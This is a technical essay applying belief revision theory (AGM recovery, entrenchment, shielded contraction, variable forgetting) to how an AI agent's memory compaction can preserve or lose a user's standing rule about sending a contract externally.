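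Recovering the whole belief set may not bring back the reason for a prohibition. Rule r is (e ∧ ¬a) → ¬m, which is true whenever ¬m is true. If the assistant stores e and ¬a, and someone adds ¬m, then r follows again and the belief set is the same as before. But the stored lines are now e, ¬a and ¬m. This is the summary from the first worked example, in which the prohibition remains even after the user approves.

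### Cleopatra and George

The best-known objections to recovery come from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, and they are easier to follow if the postulate is put in an equivalent form. Adding p to K ÷ p restores a belief q exactly when K ÷ p already contains p → q. Recovery therefore requires K ÷ p to keep the conditional "if p, then q" for every belief q in K.

In one of Hansson's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, and therefore that she had a son or a daughter. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for this was a novel.

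In the other example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Because the contraction left in place the belief that "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", they must again conclude that he is a mass murderer.

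The contract assistant can make the same mistake. After adding world 1, it believes that if sending is not permitted, the user has not approved (¬m → ¬a). If the legal department then blocks the contract for reasons of its own, the assistant concludes that the user never approved it.

Makinson had already questioned recovery in the 1980s and introduced the name *withdrawals* for contractions that need not satisfy it. According to Fermé, Makinson argued in 1997 that the counterexamples arise as soon as a contraction uses the idea that someone believes one thing *only because of* another. The reader believes in the son only because of the book, but a belief set cannot record that. On this view, the examples add information about reasons that the theory does not represent, so they do not show that recovery is wrong for a bare belief set.

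This defends recovery as logic but makes it less useful for agents. An agent's beliefs come from particular messages and tool results, and a good memory records which ones, so the cases Makinson sets aside are the normal ones for agents. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Recovery is entirely natural under the interpretation of contraction it proposes, but may be open to question when contraction represents an actual change of belief, as it does when an agent shortens its memory.

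Chopra and colleagues defend recovery when the removal and the restoration come from the same source. If someone says that Cleopatra had no children and then takes it back, there is no longer a reason to give up the old beliefs, so they should return. The original reason remains if a different person says that she had a child. For the assistant, this would mean restoring everything when a user says "forget the approval rule" and then "no, keep it", but not in response to a colleague's remark. An author field, as in the contract records, would let the assistant distinguish the two cases.

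However, this defence works only because Chopra and colleagues changed the example so that the reader hears that Cleopatra had no children. In the version with the novel, the same friend could later add that Cleopatra did have a child, but this would not make the book any more reliable.

Hansson looked for a weaker condition against needless losses and proposed *core-retainment*. A contraction by p may drop a belief q only if q contributes in some way to K implying p. More precisely, some belief set K′ within K must not imply p on its own but must imply it once q is added. This looks much more modest than recovery, but on belief sets it implies recovery. The proof is short:

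1. Suppose q is in K. Then p → q is in K as well, because it follows from q.
2. Suppose the contraction drops p → q. By core-retainment, some K′ does not contain p but implies p once p → q is added.
3. K′ must then contain (p → q) → p. This sentence is logically equivalent to p, so K′ contains p after all, which contradicts step 2.
4. The contraction therefore keeps p → q, and q returns when p does.

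p → q can never help to prove p, so a contraction that drops only what helps to prove p must keep p → q. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) mentions the "pertinacity of recovery", meaning that recovery keeps turning out to follow from other postulates.

Attempts to avoid recovery on belief sets have had side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes severe withdrawal as the most plausible of these attempts. But severe withdrawal requires that, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then giving up the belief about the car would make her lose the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for recovery has found wide acceptance.

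Fermé proposes *proxy recovery*, which requires only that some sentence in K, not necessarily the one removed, restores all of K when added back. With a finite stock of basic sentences, this rules nothing out, because the sentence can be the entire original memory written as one conjunction. Loading a saved transcript does much the same for an agent.

### Contracting the stored lines

Hansson's other answer was to apply contraction to belief bases, the sentences that someone has explicitly stored. The assistant's base is {e, ¬a, r}. It takes all three lines to imply ¬m, so there are three remainders, each missing one line:

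| Lines kept | What does not return after adding ¬m |
|---|---|
| e and r | ¬a |
| ¬a and r | e |
| e and ¬a | nothing, because r follows from ¬m |

In the message from the train, the user is unsure only about the approval, not the address or the rule, so the assistant should keep e and r. This choice violates recovery, because ¬a does not return. Only the remainder that drops the rule satisfies recovery.

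The failure to restore ¬a is reasonable. If the assistant later learns that sending is still not permitted, the user may not have approved, or the user may have approved but some other obstacle remains (world 2). Fermé asks critics of recovery why giving up p should make any new worlds possible in which p is true. One possible answer, from the contract example, is that the assistant excluded world 2 only because it believed ¬a, so it has no reason to exclude world 2 after giving up ¬a.

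Recovery fits the purpose here badly. With three basic sentences, 120 belief sets add nothing to the assistant's original beliefs and no longer imply ¬m. Recovery excludes 105 of them, including 49 that still contain the rule. Of the 15 it allows, 8 have lost the rule.

For bases, Hansson replaces recovery with *relevance*. Let A be the base and A ÷ p the result. If a line q is in A but not in A ÷ p, there must be a set A′ such that

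A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, p ∉ Cn(A′) and p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q})

That is, it must be possible to take the lines that remain, perhaps put some others back, and get a set that does not imply p but would if q were added. Core-retainment for bases is the same condition without the requirement that A′ include everything that remains. Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and *uniformity*. Uniformity requires that removing either of two sentences give the same result if exactly the same subsets of the base imply them.

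A second rule shows why the difference between relevance and core-retainment matters. Suppose the assistant has also stored d (the contract is a draft) and s (drafts may not go to external addresses). It now has two reasons for ¬m, both of which depend on e. If the assistant learns that the lawyer may have joined the firm, giving up e is enough to remove ¬m. Core-retainment would also allow it to delete s, because s was part of a reason for ¬m. Relevance would not allow this, because once e is gone, s can restore ¬m only together with e, and e and the approval rule already imply ¬m without s. The assistant will need s for the next external address, so a developer should require relevance.

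Kernel contraction, a more general method, permits the extra loss. A *kernel* is a set of lines that implies p but would not if any line were removed. The method removes at least one line from each kernel. Here it could remove e from one kernel and s from the other, although removing e alone would stop both from implying p.

Relevance prevents the removal of uninvolved lines, but it does not determine which of the involved lines to remove. In the original three-line base, the assistant can satisfy relevance by keeping e and r or by keeping e and ¬a.

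Contracting a base can also lose information worth keeping. Fermé cites a database example from 1983, in which a user deletes the entry that Hughes supplies tiles for the Space Shuttle. It may still be true that Hughes supplies tiles, that it supplies parts for the Shuttle and that the Shuttle uses tiles. None of these facts has its own entry, so they are all lost unless someone stores them separately.

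### Kumiho, a memory system built on these postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to a working product. The system, Kumiho, stores each memory as an item with a series of revisions that never change, and a movable tag marks the current revision. To revise a belief, the system writes a new revision and moves the tag to it. To contract by A without erasing anything, it either removes the tags from every revision that contains A or marks the item as deprecated, which hides it from the agent's normal searches.

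Park claims that Kumiho satisfies five postulates for revision (success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality) and two for contraction (relevance and core-retainment), and that it violates recovery by design. An automated suite of 49 test scenarios found no violations of the other seven postulates. The claim about the revision postulates is fairly well supported, but Park's proofs mostly rely on a large restriction, that the memory consists of basic facts, none of which implies or contradicts another.

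The contract example does not meet this assumption, since r connects three basic sentences. If the assistant tries to remove ¬m, Kumiho searches for revisions that contain ¬m, finds none and removes nothing. The memory still implies ¬m, so the contraction has failed. Park acknowledges that the system does not touch beliefs that imply A only jointly, and calls this a deliberate choice to keep the computation manageable. If the user writes "you may send it", Kumiho can add m while e, ¬a and r stay in place, which leaves the memory inconsistent unless the agent notices the conflict.

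The proofs of relevance and core-retainment have a more basic problem. A single revision may hold several beliefs, and contracting by one removes the whole revision. Suppose one revision records both the time of a meeting and the user's rule about outside email. When the meeting is cancelled, the assistant contracts by the meeting time and loses the rule too. Relevance allows this loss only if adding the rule back could help imply the meeting time, and it can't. Park concedes that adding the other belief "does not by itself restore" the contracted one, but argues that it is enough for the two to have been stored together. But both postulates require a logical connection, so Kumiho violates them whenever it removes an unrelated belief in this way.

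Park's argument against recovery depends on the same feature. In the paper's example, a revision contains A, B and C. Contracting by A removes all three, and adding A back creates a new revision that contains only A, so recovery fails. This happens because the system stores several beliefs together, though Park attributes it to the fact that revisions never change. Kumiho can also store one belief per item. Contracting by A would then remove only A, and adding it back would restore everything.

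When the facts are independent, any contraction that satisfies relevance also satisfies recovery. Only A itself helps to imply A, so relevance allows the system to remove nothing else, and adding A back restores the original base. Park is right that a belief base can satisfy relevance and violate recovery, as the base with e and r does. But this requires logically connected sentences, which Park's proofs do not cover.

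The practical argument is stronger. Kumiho can restore an earlier state by moving a tag back to an old revision, and it can show what the agent believed on any past date. A rollback brings back the original lines and their sources, whereas recovery guarantees only the same consequences. But someone still has to know that a rollback is needed, since the agent cannot see deprecated items unless a search explicitly includes them.

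Kumiho may be a good memory system even though these proofs fail. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system recalls constraints that users only implied, Park reports 93.3% accuracy. The benchmark's creators got results in the mid-80s when they repeated the test, and the best published alternative scored 45.7%. These figures measure recall, so they don't show whether removing a belief leaves unrelated rules unchanged.

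### When a deleted belief should not return

Some deletions are meant to be irreversible. Suppose an assistant knows that a client has cancer, and therefore that the client is ill. The client asks the firm to delete all information about their health, and the assistant contracts by "the client is ill". It must also give up the diagnosis, because having cancer implies being ill. But recovery requires the assistant to keep the conditional "if the client is ill, the client has cancer". If a colleague later mentions that the client is off sick, the assistant can infer the diagnosis.

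This case has the same problem as the George example, but it is worse because the conclusion here is true. Anyone who can read the memory also learns something from the conditional itself, even if no colleague ever mentions an illness.

A developer can avoid this within the AGM theory by removing the conditional first and the illness second. Inclusion then guarantees that the second contraction does not restore the conditional. But the developer has to do this for every sensitive belief that the remaining memory could restore.

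A belief base is safer in this respect. If "the client is ill" and "the client has cancer" are separate lines, contracting by the first deletes both and creates no conditional. The greater danger for a stored summary is probably a line that nobody thought of as medical, such as "moved the client's meeting because of chemotherapy". The relevant postulate here is success, which requires that the remaining lines no longer imply the diagnosis.

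In Kumiho, the diagnosis would stay in the archive even after a correct contraction, and an operator could retrieve it by including deprecated items in a search. This helps if the agent dropped a rule by mistake, but a client who asked for deletion would want the old revisions erased too.

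## Ranking what may be given up first: entrenchment and protected items

After the message "I may have cleared the contract already, not sure", the assistant has to stop believing that it isn't allowed to send the contract. The six basic postulates let it do so by dropping the approval rule, so a developer who wants to keep the rule has to add a preference for giving up other beliefs first. In the 1980s Gärdenfors proposed *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner gives them up.

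### Five conditions on the ranking

Write p ≤ q if q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q if q is strictly more entrenched. Gärdenfors's five postulates are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s | The ranking has no loops |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" is as entrenched as the weaker of the two |
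| Minimality | If K is consistent, p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Sentences the reasoner does not believe come last |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths come first |

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, justify dominance on the grounds that if p implies q, anyone who gives up q must also give up p, so there is no point in holding on to p more firmly than to q. Conjunctiveness has a similar basis, because giving up "p and q" requires giving up only one of them. Together with transitivity, these two postulates make any two sentences comparable.

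Possible worlds offer an easy way to build such a ranking. Suppose that overlooking an approval is a fairly ordinary mistake (1 point), misjudging whether the address is external is a less likely one (2 points), and the user's rule not being in force is the most far-fetched (3 points). A world's score is the sum of the mistakes the assistant would be making if that world were the real one:

| World | e | a | m | What the assistant would have wrong | Score |
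|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | approval | 1 |
| 2 | true | true | false | approval | 1 |
| 3 | true | false | true | rule | 3 |
| 4 | true | false | false | nothing | 0 |
| 5 | false | true | true | address and approval | 3 |
| 6 | false | true | false | address and approval | 3 |
| 7 | false | false | true | address | 2 |
| 8 | false | false | false | address | 2 |

A sentence's rank is the lowest score of any world that makes it false. The rule r is false only in world 3, so it has rank 3. The sentence e is false in worlds 5 to 8 and has rank 2. The sentences ¬a and ¬m are false in world 1 and have rank 1. Sentences that the assistant does not believe are false in world 4 and have rank 0. Logical truths rank above every number because they are false in no world.

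Ranks calculated in this way satisfy the five postulates. For example, they satisfy dominance because if p implies q, every world that makes q false also makes p false, so p cannot rank higher than q.

### From a ranking to a contraction

The ranking determines what survives when the assistant gives up p:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth

The sentence p ∨ q ("p or q") is false only where p and q are both false, so if it ranks higher than p, then q is still true in all the least far-fetched worlds where p is false. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* states this test as whether each belief would still hold if p were false. For the contract, the test is what would still hold if sending were permitted.

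| Belief q | Rank of ¬m | Rank of ¬m ∨ q | Does q stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (the approval rule) | 1 | 3 | yes |
| e (the address is external) | 1 | 2 | yes |
| ¬a (the user has not approved) | 1 | 1 | no |

The assistant gives up ¬a and keeps e and r. It adds only world 1, which has the lowest score of the four worlds where sending is permitted.

If the scores are reversed, so that the absence of the rule counts for 1 point and an overlooked approval counts for 3, World 3 becomes the nearest world in which sending is permitted. The assistant then adds World 3, keeps e and ¬a, and loses the rule.

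A tie in rank can also make the assistant give up the rule. If r and ¬a both have rank 1, worlds 1 and 3 are equally near, so the assistant adds both worlds and loses both beliefs. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that the theory does not let a reasoner choose between two equally entrenched beliefs when only one has to go. A developer who gives every line in a summary the same importance should therefore expect the assistant to lose more than necessary.

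Contractions built from a ranking satisfy the six basic postulates, including recovery, and two supplementary ones about giving up "p and q". Anything that survives giving up p and survives giving up q must survive giving up "p and q". If giving up "p and q" removes p, whatever survives must also survive giving up p alone. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates exactly when some entrenchment ranking generates it. Contractions built from the reversed ranking therefore satisfy them too, so the supplementary postulates make the assistant's choices consistent with one another but do not guarantee that they are safe.

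A ranking can also be inferred from what an agent drops. Unless "p and q" is a logical truth, p ≤ q holds exactly when the agent drops p on giving up "p and q". A developer could tell a system that one of two commitments is mistaken, without saying which, and see what it removes. The coding summaries that kept feature requirements and lost exclusions suggest that exclusions rank near the bottom.

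### Rules, instances and room

Dominance has the awkward consequence that a standing instruction can never be more entrenched than any of its instances. For example, "No email to outside addresses without approval" implies the same restriction for the lawyer, the accountant and every other outside address. If the list of addresses is fixed, the general rule is exactly as entrenched as the least entrenched of these restrictions.

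If the user says, "You might not need to ask me about the lawyer," the assistant must give up the requirement to ask before emailing the lawyer, along with the general rule that implies it. On a belief set, the restrictions on the other addresses can stay. In a summary that stores only the general rule, deleting that line removes those restrictions too. The best replacement would be "no email to outside addresses other than the lawyer's without approval", but contraction on a belief base can only delete lines, not add them.

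Dominance allows a rule to outrank facts it does not imply. Gärdenfors wanted reasoners to keep natural laws over single observations because laws explain more, and r likewise ranks above e and ¬a in the example. A summary with room for either a general rule or one of its instances should keep the rule, which implies the instance, so the ranking should not be read as an order for deleting lines.

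The ranking also doesn't reflect how long each belief is. If one line of rank 3 takes up 90 tokens and five lines of rank 2 take up 20 each, a developer with room for 100 tokens has to choose between them, and the ranking doesn't show how many lower-ranked items are worth one higher-ranked item. Doyle shows that if the highest-ranked item always wins, a method that must choose between the best of 1,001 beliefs of nearly equal value and the other thousand will discard the thousand. That is sensible if the one is a ban on sending contracts and the thousand are file names, but not if the thousand are also bans.

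Doyle ranks whole memories instead of single beliefs, so that their size can count. He proves that if the preferences respect the AGM theory's assumption that believing more is always better, contraction by picking a best memory satisfies all eight postulates. Without that assumption, only closure, success and inclusion are guaranteed. Vacuity can fail because an agent that prefers a smaller memory may drop beliefs even when asked to remove something it never believed. Compaction also drops beliefs to make the memory smaller, so a developer who lets length count cannot expect all the AGM guarantees.

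### Cutting the list at one level

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, propose a simpler rule, which compares q directly with p:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < q or p is a logical truth

This *severe withdrawal* removes everything ranked at or below p. Rott and Pagnucco defend it with the principle that anything ranked at least as high as something else should be treated no worse. Ordinary contraction breaks this principle because it adds the nearest worlds where p is false and leaves out worlds just as near where p is true.

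For the contract, severe withdrawal gives a better result than ordinary contraction, which keeps a → m, the unwanted claim that any approval permits the assistant to send the contract. When the assistant gives up ¬m by severe withdrawal, it adds world 2 as well as world 1, since both score 1. It keeps e and r but no longer believes a → m.

Severe withdrawal can also remove unrelated beliefs. Suppose the assistant also believes, with rank 1, that a meeting is at three, and suppose that being wrong about both the meeting and the approval scores 2. Ordinary contraction by ¬m keeps the belief about the meeting, but severe withdrawal deletes it because its rank is not higher than that of ¬m, which is also 1. Rott and Pagnucco call this effect a "bitter pill" that anyone who accepts their principle has to swallow.

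Severe withdrawal is probably the closest thing in the theory to a compactor that scores every item and drops all those below a threshold. Its results are nested, meaning that of any two removals, one leaves everything the other leaves and possibly more. Losing unrelated low-ranked items may even be welcome when the aim is to free room, but it is a fault when the aim is to correct one belief. A developer who uses the same scores for both jobs should therefore use a different rule for each.

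Fermé, Garapa, Nayak and colleagues (2024) study "ring withdrawals", whose results lie between those of ordinary contraction and severe withdrawal. Lindström and Rabinowicz had argued that a reasonable contraction should fall in this range. In the contract example, the ideal result would drop a → m and keep the meeting.

### Items that may never go

Only logical truths have the top rank under maximality, and an AGM reasoner can give up anything else under the success postulate. Standard AGM theory therefore cannot express a non-logical constraint that must never be given up, however high its rank.

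*Weak-Ensconcement for Shielded Base Contraction* (Mercado, Grimaldi and Rodriguez, 2023) gives the example of a robot, Asimov, that believes it must not injure human beings and that Alex is a human. A user tells it to attack Alex. To obey, the robot has to give up the belief that it must not injure Alex. Success requires that this belief no longer follow from the robot's remaining beliefs, so the robot must also give up either the general rule or the belief that Alex is human, though neither should be open to removal.

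Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson introduced *shielded contraction* in 2001 for such cases. It uses an ordinary contraction ÷ and a set R of sentences that the agent is willing to retract:

K ∼ p = K ÷ p if p ∈ R, and K ∼ p = K otherwise

A request to remove a protected item simply has no effect. Mercado and colleagues list conditions that R may have to meet, and two of them matter a good deal for an agent:

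- If p is protected, so is everything that follows from p.
- Everything protected still follows from the memory after any contraction, whatever sentence the agent was giving up.

The second condition is needed because software might refuse every request to delete r and still lose r while giving up ¬m, as happened with the reversed ranking. The software therefore has to check the result as well as the request.

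One can build a shielded contraction from a ranking by dropping maximality, so that sentences that aren't logical truths can rank as high as logical truths. In the contract example, this means treating world 3 as impossible. The assistant then keeps r whatever else it gives up, but it can still lose the prohibition by giving up e. Asimov has the same problem if only its general rule is protected, because it can stop believing that Alex is human.

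Protecting all three lines would be worse. The prohibition follows from them, so it would be protected too, and the assistant could never give up ¬a, even after the user approved the contract. A developer should therefore protect the rule and leave its conditions open to change, but make sure that compaction does not change them. The definition of R does not distinguish between a request from the user, who may withdraw the rule, and a request from the compaction software, which may not, so an agent needs a different set R for each.

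Protecting a belief from removal also does not control which new beliefs the assistant adds. Suppose a colleague writes, "That one is cleared to go", and the assistant accepts m as true. The nearest world where m is true is world 1, in which the user has approved. The assistant then infers an approval that nobody gave, because the rule ranks high and ¬a ranks low.

Makinson's *screened revision*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects any new information that contradicts a set of core beliefs. If r were the only core belief, screened revision would not reject m, because m is consistent with r. Adding e and ¬a to the core would block the colleague's message, but it would also block the user's real approval. The assistant has to check who wrote the message before it accepts the content.

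### Why the ranking itself has to survive

Two assistants that store the same three lines, e, ¬a and r, can respond differently to the user's next message if they rank the lines differently. Their histories then fail the test for when two histories may share a memory. A summary that keeps every belief but drops the ranking therefore loses information that affects later actions.

Fermé asks whether the order of preference is part of the stored information or part of the operation that changes it. For an agent, it is probably some of each. A general policy, such as ranking the user's rules above tool results, can be built into the software, where compaction does not affect it. But a user may also say, "This one really matters," which moves r up the ranking without adding any belief about emails or addresses. Belief revision theorists have studied such changes, including ones that give a sentence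 the same rank as another, as when a user says, "Treat this like the confidentiality rule." If the summary does not record the new rank, the user's remark has no lasting effect.

A reasoner with no ranking treats every world outside its current beliefs as equally far-fetched. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes how such a reasoner, when new information contradicts its beliefs, keeps the new information and discards everything else, which Hans Rott calls "amnesic" revision. If the assistant accepted m this way, it would forget both the rule and the fact that the address is external. A language model reading an unranked summary would more likely make up its own ranking from the wording, and nobody could predict that ranking.

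The AGM postulates govern a single change and leave open what ranking the reasoner has afterwards. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision, and Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez later adapted them to contraction. In terms of worlds, their conditions on giving up p are as follows:

- Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves.
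- Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves.
- If a world where p is false was more plausible than one where p is true, it stays more plausible.
- If it was at least as plausible, it stays at least as plausible.

The second of these conditions can preserve the approval rule. After the user's uncertain message, the assistant has given up ¬m and considers worlds 1 and 4 possible. It still believes that without approval, sending is not permitted. Then a colleague writes, "You might not need approval for that one", and the assistant decides to give up that belief too. The belief is false only in worlds 3 and 7, so the assistant must add at least one of them to the worlds it considers possible.

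In world 7 the address is internal, and in world 3 the rule is not in force. World 7 originally ranks ahead of world 3, with scores of 2 and 3. Sending is permitted in both worlds, so ¬m is false in both, and giving up ¬m must not change their order. The assistant therefore adds world 7, keeps the rule and has a reason to check the address again. Without the condition, the first change could have put world 3 ahead and the second would then have removed the rule, even though each step would have satisfied all eight AGM postulates.

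The conditions do not fully determine the new ranking, because they leave some freedom in how worlds where p is true move relative to worlds where p is false. Theorists have proposed many ways to settle this but have not agreed on one. A developer can still use the conditions as a test, by checking whether two commitments have switched order after a compaction that gave no reason to reorder them.

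### Usefulness or authority

Someone has to supply the ranking. For Gärdenfors, a more entrenched belief is one that is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. This definition suits a scientist choosing between hypotheses, but it is risky for an agent with a task. The location of a file helps the assistant send the contract, while the approval rule only hinders it, so ranking by usefulness for finishing the task would put the rule near the bottom.

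In law, the ranking can instead come from the authority of whoever made each rule. Alchourrón and Makinson worked on hierarchies of regulations in 1981, before the AGM theory, and used an order among regulations to help decide which should give way. In the Brazilian example, if the constitution named the capital and an ordinary statute placed the administration there, the statute would give way to the new rule about Rio de Janeiro. An agent could use the author field in each commitment record to rank the firm's policy above the user's instructions, and the user's instructions above a colleague's remarks.

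A ranking by authority gives no sensible order between r and e, because the user can decide whether approval is necessary but not whether the lawyer's address is external. It seems better to rank instructions by who gave them and facts by how good the evidence is, although the assistant then has to combine two rankings.

Contraction raises further difficulties when applied to rules. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre replaced the sentences in the AGM theory with rules, each consisting of a condition and what it requires. They found that results about belief bases carry over fairly well, but that the six basic postulates for belief sets are consistent only in some logics of rules, because of the recovery postulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, those who apply the AGM model to norms have generally had to modify it extensively. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, for example, added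 an explicit representation of time to deal with retroactive laws. An assistant would need a similar addition if a user wrote, "My approval from this morning never counted."

### Agents without a complete ranking

Doyle's main objection is that agents seldom have the information that entrenchment requires. The three lines about the contract generate 128 logically distinct beliefs, and the ranking must compare every pair. If each world gets one score, 20 basic sentences would require over a million scores. Dominance adds more work, because checking it means working out which sentences imply which, and no general procedure can do this in richer logics.

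Doyle argues that people have only partial criteria for ranking beliefs. They may prefer a belief because it is more specific, more recent, held for longer, more probable or from a higher authority. Each criterion leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked, and the criteria often conflict. If the legal department banned the contract last week and the user approved it today, the ban comes from a higher authority but the approval is more recent.

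It would be convenient to have a general method for combining the criteria into one ranking. Doyle and Michael Wellman proved that no method can meet five reasonable conditions when there are more than two options:

- It works for any set of partial criteria and produces a consistent order.
- If one criterion prefers X to Y and none prefers Y to X, the overall order prefers X.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
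- No single criterion always decides.
- If any criterion can compare X and Y, the overall order can too.

The proof adapts a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with criteria in place of voters.

A developer can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions, most obviously the fourth. The software could compare two items by authority, then by recency if authority does not separate them, and then by specificity. Doyle considers such fixed orders inflexible and expects them to need constant manual correction. This drawback is serious for general knowledge but much less so for a short list of standing instructions. Most firms would want the legal department's ban to always take precedence, even over a user's more recent approval.

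Another reply is to rank only the stored lines. Mercado and colleagues describe a method called *ensconcement*, which requires that the lines ranked above any given line do not jointly imply it. The assistant then needs only three positions, r above e above ¬a, and can derive every other belief's position from them. Contracting by ¬m leaves e and r, as it should. But the method also deletes unrelated lines ranked at or below ¬a. If the meeting has its own line there, the assistant forgets the meeting, much as it does under severe withdrawal.

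Lindström and Rabinowicz instead accept that some beliefs are incomparable in entrenchment. They replace conjunctiveness with a weaker postulate: if q and s are each at least as entrenched as p, then so is "q and s". An incomplete ranking of this kind is equivalent to a family of complete rankings and contains only the comparisons they all share. There may then be several acceptable ways to revise the same beliefs.

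Suppose the assistant cannot compare r with ¬a, and learns from a reliable source that sending is permitted. One acceptable revision is that the user has approved the contract, and the other is that the approval rule is no longer in force. Both permit sending this contract, but they differ on the next email to an outside address, so the assistant should ask the user which is true before sending that email.

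## Removing a whole subject from memory: variable forgetting

Contraction removes one belief at a time, but an agent that is short of space usually needs to drop a whole subject, such as a past meeting, and it may have stored dozens of lines about it. Variable forgetting does this in one step. A developer lists the terms the agent no longer needs, and the operation keeps everything that follows from the memory and can be stated in the remaining terms. It doesn't need a ranking of beliefs, because there is only one correct result for a given memory and list of terms.

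### Replacing a term by true and by false

The logician George Boole used the method in 1854 to eliminate terms from an argument, and Lin and Reiter introduced it to AI in 1994. To forget a basic sentence p in a memory φ, replace p by "true" everywhere, then by "false" everywhere, and join the two results with "or":

forget(φ, p) = φ[p/true] ∨ φ[p/false]

Since p is either true or false, at least one of the two versions holds whenever φ does, so the result follows from φ.

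Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, illustrate this with a menu that offers red or white wine, where fish calls for white and beef calls for red. Replacing "fish" with true leaves white wine, and replacing it with false leaves red or white wine. Both results keep the rule about beef. Joining them with "or" gives the second, weaker result, so the rule about fish disappears and the rest of the menu stays.

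Every possible world has a twin that differs from it only in whether p is true. When an agent forgets p, its memory also allows the twin of each world it already allowed. The memory then has no information about p, because whatever it allows with p true it also allows with p false.

*A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) gives a second method for memories written as a list of "or" sentences. It combines each sentence that contains p with each sentence that contains "not p" by cancelling p, so "p or q" and "not p, or s" give "q or s". It then deletes every sentence that mentions p. The result is equivalent to Boole's, but this method shows more clearly what happens to a rule.

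### What the operation guarantees

Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Knowledge Forgetting*, proposed four postulates:

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weakening | The old memory implies the new one |
| Positive persistence | If a sentence followed before and does not depend on the forgotten terms, it still follows |
| Negative persistence | If a sentence did not follow before and does not depend on the forgotten terms, it still does not follow |
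| Irrelevance | One can write the new memory without the forgotten terms |

They proved that these postulates completely determine the result in a standard logic of knowledge. Delgrande extended the proof to other logics and pointed out that negative persistence is redundant, since a weaker memory cannot have new consequences. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (Su, Sattar and colleagues, 2014) cites an equivalent description, in which the result is the strongest consequence of the memory that is independent of the forgotten terms.

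The order in which an agent forgets terms doesn't matter either. Forgetting ten terms over ten rounds leaves the same memory as forgetting them all at once, whereas ordinary compaction tends to lose more commitments in every round.

The guarantee also covers information that arrives later, as long as it doesn't use the forgotten terms. Suppose the agent learns q, and s follows from q together with the old memory. Then the old memory already implied "if q, then s". Forgetting kept this sentence because it doesn't use the forgotten terms, so s also follows from q together with the new memory. But the guarantee doesn't cover a message that uses a forgotten term or makes the agent give up a belief, and a user's approval of the contract can do both.

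### Forgetting the approval

Suppose the assistant stores only e (the address is external) and the user's rule r, with no record of whether the user has approved. A developer decides that approvals take up too much space and has the assistant forget a:

- With a true, the rule's condition is false, so the rule has no effect and e is left.
- With a false, the rule becomes e → ¬m, which together with e gives e ∧ ¬m.
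- Joined with "or", these give e ∨ (e ∧ ¬m), which is equivalent to e.

The rule is gone, so although the assistant knows that the address is external, nothing in its memory makes this a reason not to send the contract.

Now suppose the memory also contains ¬a, as in the original example:

- With a true, the line ¬a is false, so the whole memory is false.
- With a false, e ∧ ¬m is left, as before.
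- Joined with "or", these give e ∧ ¬m.

This time the assistant keeps the prohibition, but without any mention of approval. It started with only world 4 and has added world 2, which differs only in that the user has approved; the assistant still may not send the contract there. If the user approves tomorrow, the message contradicts nothing in memory, so the assistant has no reason to give up ¬m. The summary {e, ¬a, ¬m} from the first worked example had the same fault, but it at least recorded that the approval was missing.

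Both results satisfy all four postulates. "Sending is banned until the user approves" depends on the term for approval, so positive persistence does not protect it.

The assistant also has to forget a from the whole memory at once. If it forgets a from each of the three lines separately, e is unchanged but ¬a and r each become a logical truth, so only e remains and the ban is lost. Zhang and Zhou prove that forgetting from separate pieces and combining the results never keeps more than forgetting from the whole, and can keep less. Software that summarises a long history in chunks could lose a ban this way if the rule is in one chunk and the evidence that nobody has given approval is in another.

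### Terms that must stay

Forgetting either of the rule's other terms also causes trouble:

| Term to forget | What is left of {e, r} | What is left of {e, ¬a, r} |
|---|---|---|
| a (the user has approved) | e | e ∧ ¬m |
| e (the address is external) | ¬a → ¬m | ¬a ∧ ¬m |
| m (sending is permitted) | e | e ∧ ¬a |

If the assistant forgets e, it can no longer lift the ban when it learns that the lawyer has joined the firm. If it forgets m, it has no ban.

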